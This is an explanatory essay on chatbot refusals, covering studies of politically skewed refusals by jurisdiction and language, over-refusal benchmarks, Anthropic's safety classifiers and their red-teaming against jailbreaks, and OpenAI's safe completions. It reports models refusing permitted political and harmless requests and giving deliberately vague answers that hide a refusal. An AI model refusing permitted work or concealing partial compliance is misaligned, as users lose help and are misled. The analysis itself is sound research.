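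The models more likely refused because they had learned to treat Taiwan as a dangerous subject than because they deferred to Beijing. The requests were for attacks on Taiwan's own government and its president, Lai Ching-te, whom China's government would hardly want to protect. No Taiwanese law explains the refusals either. A model could have learned this caution from news coverage, or from safety training that rewarded caution about disputed territories, and it would then refuse both Beijing's supporters and its critics.

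### Opinions and violence

Models refused 41 percent of requests for an opinion in both groups, so the legal climate made no difference to the refusal rate. The Board counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides about equally without answering yes or no. Some readers would call that a good answer to "Should I support the Japanese government?", so the 41 percent shouldn't be read as a measure of suppressed information.

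Developers seem to have made different choices about whether their models give political opinions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were among the models that most often declined to give them, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models almost never declined. Gemini 3 Flash still wrote every critical flyer and limerick, so a model can withhold its own political opinions and still help users express theirs.

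When models did give an opinion, it varied with the jurisdiction. They were more likely to say that users should support permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. These findings seem to conflict, but the models' stated reasoning suggests an explanation. Many of the answers that advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions warned users rather than praising the government. Of 232 such answers, 57 percent mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent of the 145 that advised against protesting in permissive jurisdictions.

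DeepSeek's answers about China are harder to interpret as concern for the user. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the authorities in 84 percent of its answers about China but in only 2 percent of those about Turkey, where protesters also face legal danger. The Board counted no refusals among DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60 opinion questions about China, but every answer favoured the authorities. A test that measured only refusals would therefore have rated DeepSeek-V3 as perfectly open.

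Nearly every model refused almost all requests about violence, with refusal rates of 94 percent for permissive jurisdictions and 92 percent for restrictive ones. Only Grok 4 Fast had a sizeable gap between the two, refusing 89 percent of requests about restrictive jurisdictions and 61 percent about permissive ones. Gemini 3 Flash justified violence in 46 percent of cases, sometimes by appealing to a right to revolution. The models most willing to help peaceful critics were also the most willing to write about violence, which may be one reason other developers accept more refusals.

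### What the test can show

The cloud hosts' filters were off, so the figures apply to the models rather than the apps built on them. DeepSeek's models ran mainly on American servers, away from any filter in DeepSeek's own app, and still refused about a third of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions. These refusals almost certainly come from the weights, so anyone who installs the models gets them too.

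The test can't show intent. Restrictive jurisdictions differ from permissive ones in many ways besides their laws, including how dangerous it is to protest and what the press can report. Five jurisdictions in each group are too few to separate these influences statistically.

The Australian location is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, where a flyer against Thailand's king is legal, so the companies weren't applying Thai law to users who appeared to be in Thailand. But the system prompt didn't tell the models where the user was, and the researchers began the request by saying that there was a protest in Thailand. A human reader would probably picture somebody in Bangkok who could go to prison for handing out the flyer. The Board writes that models might be less likely to help demonstrators in Brisbane protest against events in China or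 Saudi Arabia. That may be true, but its requests described protests inside the countries being criticized.

### Models developed in China

Another way to look for government influence is to compare developers who work under different governments. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from events that China had censored on social media, Wikipedia pages it had blocked, and Human Rights Watch reports. Most of the models dated from 2023, though Pan and Xu added DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

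In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after the researchers left out the refusals.

About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. Some of these answers disputed the question, and others left out its main point. One answer about internet censorship, for example, never mentioned the Great Firewall. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu treat complete inaccuracy as a sign of censorship but acknowledge that it can also be hallucination. The answer about Liu could be either. A model that had learned little about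 him because censors removed his name from the Chinese web might well invent a biography.

Pan and Xu tested two innocent explanations for why Chinese models refuse more often than American ones. If Chinese training text were the whole cause, a model should refuse far more in Chinese than in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese developers were simply less skilled or more cautious, their models should also do badly on less sensitive questions, but most of the gap disappeared on 30 such topics.

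ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. This is a further hint that government rules led to the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic background could explain the difference just as well. Pan and Xu define censorship as restriction under government compulsion, and they say their study doesn't prove that compulsion caused the refusals. Their keyword method also counted "I don't know" as a refusal, so their figures include some abstentions, but these are unlikely to explain a gap between 60 percent and almost nothing.

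### The same request with a different city

The strongest evidence that the country itself matters comes from *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that covers newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as petitioning, then changed only the city names and the word for the government so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

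| Developers | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% refused | 24.0% refused | 28.5% refused |
| Four American models | 22.9% refused | 0.0% refused | 0.3% refused |

Kimi supplied a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because a generally cautious model would refuse the petition everywhere. The invented places also rule out a general tendency to refuse requests that name a place.

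Liu and colleagues also compared requests that only expressed an opinion with requests that would help people organise. They based this on research that found that censors of Chinese social media tolerate much criticism of the government but remove posts that could bring people together. The Chinese models partly followed this pattern, refusing 33 percent of requests to express an opinion and 60 percent of requests to organise. Even when the activity supported the government, refusals rose from 24 to 54 percent once it involved organising. For comparable activities with no political content, organising raised refusals by only 8 percentage points.

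But the models also refused 42 percent of requests that merely expressed opposition, so they were less selective than the censorship on which the theory is based. Three of the four Chinese models recognised 95 percent of simple criticism as not involving organising when the researchers asked them to classify requests instead of fulfilling them. Refusing such criticism may be collateral censorship, in which developers block more than they have to because they fear punishment.

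The American figure is more surprising because no Chinese law compels Anthropic, Google or OpenAI to refuse a petition. Yet setting the requests in China raised their models' refusal rate from zero to nearly one in four. Like the Chinese models, they refused requests to organise more often, at 15 percent compared with 0.5 percent for opinions. The pattern the Board found in the older models it tested therefore persists in at least some later ones, though the requests were different. Liu and colleagues wrote their requests in the first person, so a model could reasonably take the user to be in China and in danger.

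When the researchers compared Chinese and American models on a separate set of harmful requests, they found no firm evidence that the Chinese models were especially strict about politics. The result depended heavily on which American models they included. Overall refusal rates are a poor guide to political strictness, and the comparison using changed city names is a much better one.

### The language of the question

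When Liu and colleagues repeated their test of the Chinese models in Chinese, outright refusals became less tied to China, partly because the models deflected more often. For example, they recommended official channels or hedged their help until it was of little use. Deflections made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. Researchers who count only outright refusals, or test only in English, will miss much of this deflection.

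Noels and colleagues also found that refusals to describe political figures varied by model and language. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, and YandexGPT also did so in Spanish. Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese, while Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from other regions. The Russian result is what one would expect from restrictions aimed at a home audience, but no obvious restriction explains why Mistral, a French company's model, refused most in Arabic. Some refusals consisted only of a statement that the model had no information about the person.

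Training text can produce differences between languages without any refusal. In their *Nature* study of state media, the sociologist Hannah Waight and colleagues gave a model extra training on state-scripted text. Fortune reports that the model originally called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 state-scripted examples it called China democratic and used the Communist Party's phrase "people's democracy".

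The researchers couldn't retrain Claude or ChatGPT in this way, so they asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English one 68.8 percent of the time. In an example from AP, ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

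The comparison between languages is less conclusive than the experiment, because a model may also learn different conventions or reader expectations from Chinese text that no official wrote. According to AP, the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, though they expect governments to try. An official who orders newspapers to praise the party is usually trying to influence their readers, and any effect on a model trained on the articles years later is incidental.

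### Four possible causes

A model could refuse to write a political flyer for any of four reasons. A government may have ordered the refusal, directly or through rules that the developer obeys. The developer may have trained the model to protect users from danger. The developer may have a policy of keeping the model out of politics. Or the training data may have given the model a distorted picture of the country, without anyone at the company intending it.

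Three changes to the request would help tell them apart. The user could say that she lives in Brisbane and wants the flyer for a protest there. She could ask for the same flyer about a freer country, or make the original request in another language. The likely results would be:

| Cause | User is in Brisbane | Flyer about a freer country | Another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order | Still refuses | Writes it | Still refuses or deflects |
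| Caution about the user's safety | Writes it | Writes it | Little change |
| No political material | Still refuses | Still refuses | Little change |
| Skewed training data | Little change | Depends on the coverage | May change a lot |

These predictions are rough because safety training might work less well in a language with few training examples, and a government might care only about answers in its own language. Still, the Brisbane test would be easy to run and informative, and none of these studies included it.

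A government order is the best explanation for Chinese models' refusals to answer questions about China. Regulators enforce content rules, the refusals concentrate on subjects those rules cover, and they mostly disappear when a similar question is about a city in another country. Training data probably contributes too. Proving the government's role would require internal documents or a comparison of the base model with the finished one. If the base model could accurately continue a text about Liu Xiaobo but the finished model called him a Japanese scientist, post-training would be the likely cause of the error.

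A ban on all political material explains some American refusals but not the gap between countries. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests in both groups, which fits such a ban fairly well, but Claude Sonnet 4 wrote against Trump and King Charles every time.

That leaves caution and training data as the most plausible explanations for the gap in American models. Caution would explain the higher refusal rates for flyers and organising, and the frequent mentions of risk. But it doesn't explain the Taiwan results well, or why Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick would protect users from Thailand's king but not from Erdoğan. Training data could produce this patchy result if a model picked up loose associations between certain names and the words "illegal" or "sensitive". The Board suspects that the weak differences come from training data and the more consistent ones from later training.

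### Which causes are censorship

When a government orders a model's developer to make it refuse a question, the refusal is censorship under every definition relevant here, including the legal one. The same is true when a Chinese developer blocks a question to pass the regulator's test, even if no one told the developer to block that particular question.

An accidental refusal is an error, and the developer should fix it. Deliberate caution is harder to classify. A developer that trains its model not to write flyers against monarchs because users might go to prison is suppressing the flyers as dangerous, which meets Messina's definition of censorship. The motive is decent, but refusal is a poor method, because a warning about Thai law would protect a user in Bangkok just as well, and a user in Brisbane would still get her flyer.

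A policy against a model stating its own political opinions isn't censorship if the model will still explain the arguments and help users make their own. If the developer extends the policy so that the model also refuses to write political flyers for users, the developer is suppressing expression because it is political. Applying the rule equally to all governments makes it fairer, but the model still refuses to write the flyers.

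Skewed training data can result from censorship by someone other than the developer. If Chinese censors delete reports of a protest and a model trained on what remains can't describe it, the censors have limited what the model's users can learn, even outside China. The developer hasn't censored anything unless it knew of the gap and kept it because it preferred the result.

### Censorship by proxy

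The Board calls the spread of such restrictions "censorship-by-proxy", whether or not anyone intended it. The term is useful for cases where a company's product extends one government's speech restrictions to people whom that government's laws don't bind. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, is more cautious about blame and writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate due diligence could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

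If the developer didn't intend the restriction, the phrase describes an effect on users, and calling the developer a censor would be unfair. But ignorance is a weaker excuse once someone has published the results. If a company learns that its model writes flyers against King Charles but not against King Vajiralongkorn, and leaves it that way to avoid trouble in Thailand, the restriction is now deliberate. The same isn't true of a company that tries to fix the problem and fails.

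The effect could spread further than older forms of internet censorship. When a country demands that a social media company remove a post, the company can block it only in that country. A refusal trained into a model's weights applies wherever the model is used. Pan and Xu warn that companies outside China may unknowingly pass on censorship when they build products on Chinese models. They also found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A foreign travel company using the model would have no reason to check its hotel recommendations for political censorship.

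Liu and colleagues qualify this argument by noting that restrictions remain when another company runs the model only if they are in its weights, not in the software around it. Their experiments couldn't distinguish between the two kinds of restriction. The Board's results for DeepSeek on American servers suggest that at least some of the refusals do remain.

The Board asks developers to disclose government requests that affect their models, publish a policy for answering them, and tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has shaped an answer. Suzor adds continuing review by independent experts. Disclosing government requests is easy, because a company knows which ones it has received. Labeling each affected answer is much harder if the cause is an association the model learned without anyone intending it, and a model that invents policies can't be trusted to write the label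 itself. For skewed data, Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine learning specialist quoted by AP, suggests that developers stop treating thousands of copies of one state story as thousands of independent sources, and test their models in several languages.

None of the companies has to act on the Oversight Board's research. The Board's decisions bind only Meta, which funds the Board through an independent trust but had no role in the research. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes the Board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta.

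### Developers and even-handedness

AI companies did not immediately reply to AP about the study, but they might defend themselves by pointing to their published aims. Anthropic says it tries to train Claude to be politically even-handed, and the Board observed that Claude tended to answer opinion questions with facts or several points of view. xAI says it aims to "maximize" users' control, and Grok 4 Fast gave opinions freely. Both aims are reasonable, and a company with millions of users on every side of politics has good reason not to let its model promote one side.

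Whether a model appears even-handed depends on which sides a test compares. A developer might ask for one essay in favour of a tax cut and one against it, then check that the model puts equal effort into both. This test would catch a model that favours one party, but it would miss one that helps critics of the American president and refuses critics of the Thai king, because that model treats both American parties the same. It would also rate a model that refused to write either essay as perfectly even-handed, unless the developer counted refusals separately.

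The Board's own requests could serve as a broader test. GPT-5.2 refused requests for permissive and restrictive jurisdictions at almost the same rate, 23 and 24 percent. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Their results show that a developer can give critics of every government the same help, at least with flyers and limericks.

Developers can also point to signs of improvement. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that audits chatbots, found that outright refusals had become rare and that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI engaged with a wider range of views than they had a year earlier. But it also found modest evidence of softer restrictions, and most models were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post for the user to publish. The Board found a similar difference between limericks and flyers, and Liu and colleagues found one between opinions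 and petitions. Models that will discuss almost any political idea may still be less willing to help a user share it with other people.

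## Refusing harmful requests and blocking harmless ones

Few people who object when a chatbot refuses to write a protest flyer want it to explain how to make a nerve agent. An essay in Time argues that chatbots hide far too much but accepts that they should not give users instructions for making chemical or biological weapons. A developer that refused only requests for such instructions would have a strong case for doing so. But models and filters also refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and developers block some material that is merely offensive.

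### Ideas and instructions

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. In his example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the authorities may punish a man who shouts the same opinion to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, because there it leads almost directly to violence.

The philosopher T.M. Scanlon made a different distinction in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). He argued that a government may not silence speech because it might convince people that a harmful act is worth doing, since adults must be free to hear arguments and judge them. This principle doesn't protect an inventor who hands out a recipe for making nerve gas in a kitchen, because the recipe offers no argument for using the gas and only gives people who already want to kill a way to do it.

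American courts make a similar distinction. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may not punish someone for advocating violence unless he means to provoke imminent violence and is likely to succeed. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers.

Most accounts of free speech exclude bomb-making instructions because the usual remedy for bad speech, arguing against it, doesn't stop a bomb from working. A developer can use this reasoning to justify refusing to provide the instructions, but needs another reason to refuse to write an essay defending assassination, which critics can answer.

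Mill's harm principle limits the use of force, and a developer that declines a request uses none, so it needs less justification than a government would. Mill also anticipated the problem of refusing harmless requests when he discussed poisons. He wrote that the state could ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but they also buy it for useful purposes, and a ban affects every buyer. He preferred warning labels and a register of sales to a ban.

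### Adults and public information

Mill's principle doesn't support refusals meant to protect an adult from her own choices. A climber who asks how to attempt a dangerous route alone is risking mainly her own life. El Touny suggests that a chatbot could show a warning or ask whether the user is over 18 instead of blocking disturbing material. But the developer can't see who is typing. The user may be a child, to whom Mill didn't apply his principle, or someone in a crisis. This uncertainty justifies caution about a few subjects, such as suicide, but hardly about mountaineering.

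*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade rules whether the rules are just, unjust or absurd. This may block harmless requests, such as an adult's request for help getting around an absurd rule.

Another objection is that refusing to repeat public information prevents nothing. *Time* points out that users can find much of what chatbots filter out by using search engines or YouTube. But a search engine returns documents written for other readers, while a model can pick out the relevant steps, explain them to a beginner and help when something goes wrong.

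Anthropic's researchers base their safeguards on this difference. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that a non-expert needs reliable, detailed answers to nearly every question that arises in making a weapon. Their example calculation gives an attacker a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the process has ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6 percent. They acknowledge that treating the steps as independent and equally difficult is a simplification, but the calculation explains how a safeguard can be useful even when some information gets through.

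This defence works for long technical processes but not for a single fact or a famous quotation, because a model that repeats one gives the user nothing more than a search engine would.

### Counting needless refusals

Over-refusal often happens because a harmless request resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". The user wants to stop a program written in the Python programming language, but the word "kill" can make the question look like one about killing a snake.

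Researchers have built test sets from such questions. XSTest, an early one, pairs safe requests with similarly worded unsafe ones, so that a model can't do well by reacting to alarming words. OR-Bench collects harmless requests that superficially resemble dangerous instructions. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran both tests and two others on 21 open-weight models. They had two of the larger models label every answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one, then calculated two rates:

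- **Over-refusal:** the share of harmless requests that the model refused.
- **Harmful compliance:** the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely.

These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

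Llama refused about 14 times as many harmless requests as Qwen and was no better at stopping harmful ones. It declined, for example, to help create a website for "debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech". Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones.

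The models were trained differently, and making any one of them stricter might still make it refuse more harmless requests. But a developer can't cite a high refusal rate as proof that its model is safe.

Some over-refusal seems avoidable. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a helpful answer are still among its candidates for the next word. The researchers changed how the model chose between these words and those that begin a refusal, without retraining it. On average across five test sets, this reduced refusals of harmless requests by about 10 percent and slightly increased refusals of malicious ones.

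More recent models can differ just as much. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how three of Anthropic's models handled 844 records of biological sequences, some of toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 percent of the toxins but less than 7 percent of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the records. A biologist would therefore find Sonnet 5 much more obstructive than Opus 4.8, although the two refused toxins at similar rates. Because the task is narrow and specialised, the rates are weak evidence of how often the same models refuse ordinary questions.

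Researchers who count refusals also have to decide how to classify answers that fall between a refusal and full help. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale, from a direct answer to a shutdown in which the model scolds the user and declines even safe related requests. The second grade, soft or partial refusal, includes both answers that omit key details and answers that openly decline but offer a useful alternative, so it doesn't separate hidden omissions from open refusals.

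### What filters cost in real traffic

Test sets consist of difficult cases, so they exaggerate how often an ordinary user is refused needlessly. Anthropic has published figures from real traffic for the filters it calls constitutional classifiers. Its researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, then train the filters on examples of both generated by a language model. For chemical weapons, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

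The filters have improved greatly since the first version. The last column converts each rate to refusals or flags per million requests.

| Filter | Restricted subjects | Effect on Claude.ai traffic | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% refused | 440,000 |
| Improved 2025 version | Same subjects | About 1.74% wrongly refused | 17,400 |
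| Improved 2025 version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more refused | 3,800 |
| 2026 version | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% flagged | 500 |

Sharma and colleagues built the prototype to resist attack and accepted that it would refuse too many requests to be practical. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. By the team's estimate, participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. The later chemical-weapons filter stopped over 95 percent of automated attacks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone.

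Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced refusals further by checking suspicious exchanges twice. A first check that uses little compute screens every exchange, and a more accurate second check screens those the first one flags. The first check can be oversensitive because a flag alone doesn't cause a refusal. The new filter also evaluates each answer together with the question, which makes it harder for an attacker to hide dangerous instructions in a riddle or code words.

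All of these figures come from the company that sells the product, and they warrant some caution. The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the difference is not statistically significant. The 0.05 percent comes from a trial in which the filter ran on real traffic without blocking anything. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, in which case the rate of mistakes was lower than that.

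An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A filter that refuses one request in 2,000 overall could never affect a novelist but refuse a chemistry teacher every week.

### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Even when a filter is accurate, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the rest, so it blocks 950 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones.

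| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 4,995 | 5,945 |
| Let through | 50 | 994,005 | 994,055 |

Of the 5,945 requests the filter blocks, 4,995 (84 percent) are harmless. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen wherever harmful requests are rare. Here, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so blocking a tiny share of the harmless requests adds up to more blocks than catching nearly all of the harmful ones. If half of the million requests were harmful, the same filter would block 475,000 harmful requests and 2,500 harmless ones, and 0.5 percent of its blocks would be mistakes.

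*Censorship Resistance* (2014) describes the same problem for governments that censor internet traffic. When the rate of wrongful blocking is close to or above the share of traffic the censor wants to stop, much of the blocked traffic is innocent. In the example, the rate of wrongful blocking is five times the share of harmful requests.

Whether the filter is disproportionate depends on the harm it prevents as well as on the 84 percent. For every harmful request it stops, it also blocks about five harmless ones. If the harmful requests are serious attempts to make a nerve agent, stopping one justifies making five students look up their chemistry elsewhere. If they are requests for rude jokes about a politician, blocking five harmless requests is hard to justify. The human rights test for restrictions on speech requires this kind of comparison.

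Another part of the test is whether a less intrusive measure would work. If wrongful blocks were reduced to 0.05 percent of harmless requests, about 500 of some 1,450 blocked requests would be harmless, or roughly a third. A second check, a narrower list of restricted subjects or an appeal could each help. An appeal matters most to innocent users, who may give up after one refusal, while a determined attacker rewords the request and tries again.

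### Who bears the errors

Mistaken refusals affect some groups more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas note that programs for detecting toxic text often learn to associate the names of minority groups with abuse, because so much of their training text is abuse aimed at those groups. The programs then also flag ordinary writing about them.

The chat models they tested made similar mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 percent of harmless requests that mentioned Jewish people and 12 percent of those that mentioned Latinos, its two highest rates. When one user told Llama-3-8B that Judaism was their heritage and that they were proud to be Jewish, the model declined to respond, saying that its answer might seem discriminatory.

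These refusals also protect some groups better than others. Many of the models were strict about abuse aimed at racial and religious groups but more willing to comply with abuse aimed at disabled people. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9 percent of the hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group on any model. Most of the models were small, and some are several generations old, so current products may do better.

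Raw refusal rates can exaggerate such differences. If a test contains more hostile text about one group, a model will refuse more requests that mention the group, even if the group's name doesn't affect its decisions. Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for this, and the rates changed by at most about two percentage points, which is too little to explain why a model refuses one in six harmless requests about Jewish people.

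These companies probably didn't decide to stop Jewish users from talking about their heritage, so the refusals aren't censorship under a definition that requires intent. But a filter meant to protect a group from abuse makes it harder for its members to write about themselves.

### The Lenny Bruce test

Chatbots' refusals in 2024 to quote the comedian Lenny Bruce look more deliberate. Bruce broke religious, racial and sexual taboos in his stand-up routines in the 1950s and 1960s. A court convicted him of obscenity, and he received a posthumous pardon in 2003. According to Time, ChatGPT and Gemini both praised him for challenging the limits of free speech, but neither would give an example of what he had said. ChatGPT said it shared information only in a way that was "respectful and appropriate for all users". Gemini warned that his words could be harmful to some audiences without careful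 framing.

The test involved two chatbots and one comedian, so it can't show how common such refusals were, and both products have changed since. If an answer must be appropriate for all users, which was the reason given in ChatGPT's refusal, then nobody can get an answer that would offend the most easily offended user, not even an adult studying the history of obscenity law. Quoting Bruce doesn't give anyone the means to hurt people, and neither Mill's principle nor Scanlon's exception for instructions justifies refusing to quote him.

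If a company still doesn't want its product to repeat slurs without warning, it could put a warning before the quotation or offer a setting for adults. Refusing the quotation suppresses it because of its content, much as broadcasters did when they kept Bruce off the air.

### Company rules and human rights standards

The think tank The Future of Free Speech has compared what companies permit with what their models will write. In its 2024 study, six chatbots refused about 40 percent of 140 prompts, as Keary reports. The researchers attributed the refusals to vague and overly broad company rules on misinformation and hate speech. *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output* (2024), which they wrote for the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, says that major chatbots' policies do not meet United Nations standards. They also found that chatbots would generally argue one side of some issues but not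 the other, though the excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* describes the evidence for this as anecdotal.

The Future of Free Speech (2025) ran a similar test on eight models, with 64 prompts for each. Its prompts concerned lawful arguments about issues such as reproductive rights, colonialism and diversity programmes, whereas the Oversight Board had asked about particular rulers. The Future of Free Speech also scored each company's terms of service and usage policies, mainly against Article 19 of the ICCPR.

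| Model | Prompts, out of 16 | Terms and policies, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 16.0 | 11 |
| Llama 4 | 15.2 | 3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 15.2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.6 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 12.8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.8 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.7 | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5 | 2 |

Every model except Qwen answered at least 73 percent of the prompts. The points for prompts appear to be based on the share answered. If so, the eight models together refused about 17 percent. That is well below the 40 percent refused in 2024, but the models and prompts were different, so the drop may not be entirely due to improvement.

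Most models did much better than their companies' rules. Llama 4 answered nearly everything, although Meta's policies scored only 3 out of 16. The researchers found that rules on hate speech and disinformation were generally vague, had no clear connection to a legitimate aim, and rarely considered whether a restriction was necessary or proportionate. A company with such rules can make its model more restrictive without changing them, and a user who is refused has no clear standard to appeal to.

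The researchers acknowledge that they are unsure how human rights standards, which don't legally bind companies, apply to private conversations with a chatbot. A vague rule against hate speech does less damage if the company rarely enforces it. The overall ranking is also a poor guide to which chatbot refuses least, because it combines refusals with factors such as language support and AI literacy programmes. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, came third overall but seventh on the prompts.

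### From flat refusals to partial answers

Until recently, OpenAI trained its models to either answer a request fully or refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why the company changed this. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the details of a circuit for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model gave exact figures when they phrased the request like a technical exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording was more suspicious. Its response was based on the user's apparent intent and took too little account of what the answer would enable.

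With its new method, safe completions, OpenAI judges the answer instead. A model can answer fully, give general information without operational details, or decline and suggest alternatives. For example, it may describe how car thieves commonly work but not give detailed, actionable help with stealing a car. The policy's test is whether an answer would make harmful action materially easier. If the user states a clear intention to hurt someone, the model should decline to give even general information.

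During training, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. Full instructions for building a bomb might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so their reward would be 0. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview that scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness would get 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows.

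OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. Outside reviewers, who didn't see the company's policy, rated 90 percent of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons, the old one in 30 percent, and rated the rest as ties. GPT-5 and o3 showed a similar gap, but they differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

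OpenAI's automated grading is harder to interpret. On malicious requests, the new version's helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. But that scale by definition gives a flat refusal the lowest grade and a refusal with safety advice the next one up, so part of the gain follows from how OpenAI defined helpfulness. The human reviewers' preferences are more convincing, though OpenAI ran that study too.

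Other researchers want to improve refusals rather than reduce their number. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests a model declines, but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This does less for users whose requests are wrongly declined, but it leaves no doubt that the model has declined.

### How users take a refusal

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites a 2024 study in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than refusals that gave information or pointed them elsewhere.

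Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested this with 480 participants in the United States. Each participant rated a chatbot's answers to eight questions, imagining an innocent or malicious motive for asking each one. The answers ranged from a flat refusal, through a refusal with reasons and an offer of related information, to a partial answer and a full one. Participants liked full answers best and partial answers second. Partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings, and participants preferred full answers even when it was malicious.

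Zheng and colleagues conclude that chatbots should give partial answers more often. But they define a partial answer as one that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, without disclosing that it is a refusal. They write that it creates an "illusion of compliance". Participants rated such answers higher than flat refusals even for transparency, meaning openness about how the model makes decisions. Yet "I can't answer that" is more open, because the user at least learns that the model has declined.

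The participants were also playing roles, and each exchange was a single question and answer, so the experiment measured first impressions. These are a poor way to judge whether concealment is acceptable, because someone who later discovered that a chatbot had been deliberately vague about her own medication might be much angrier than someone it had openly refused to answer.

### Less censorious or less visible

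A partial answer is less restrictive than a flat refusal if the user knows it is partial. She gets more of what she asked for and can look elsewhere for the rest. GPT-5's answer to the pyrotechnics question was openly partial. It contained an explicit refusal to give detailed instructions, the names of the safety standards that professionals follow, and an offer to help with a checklist for suppliers.

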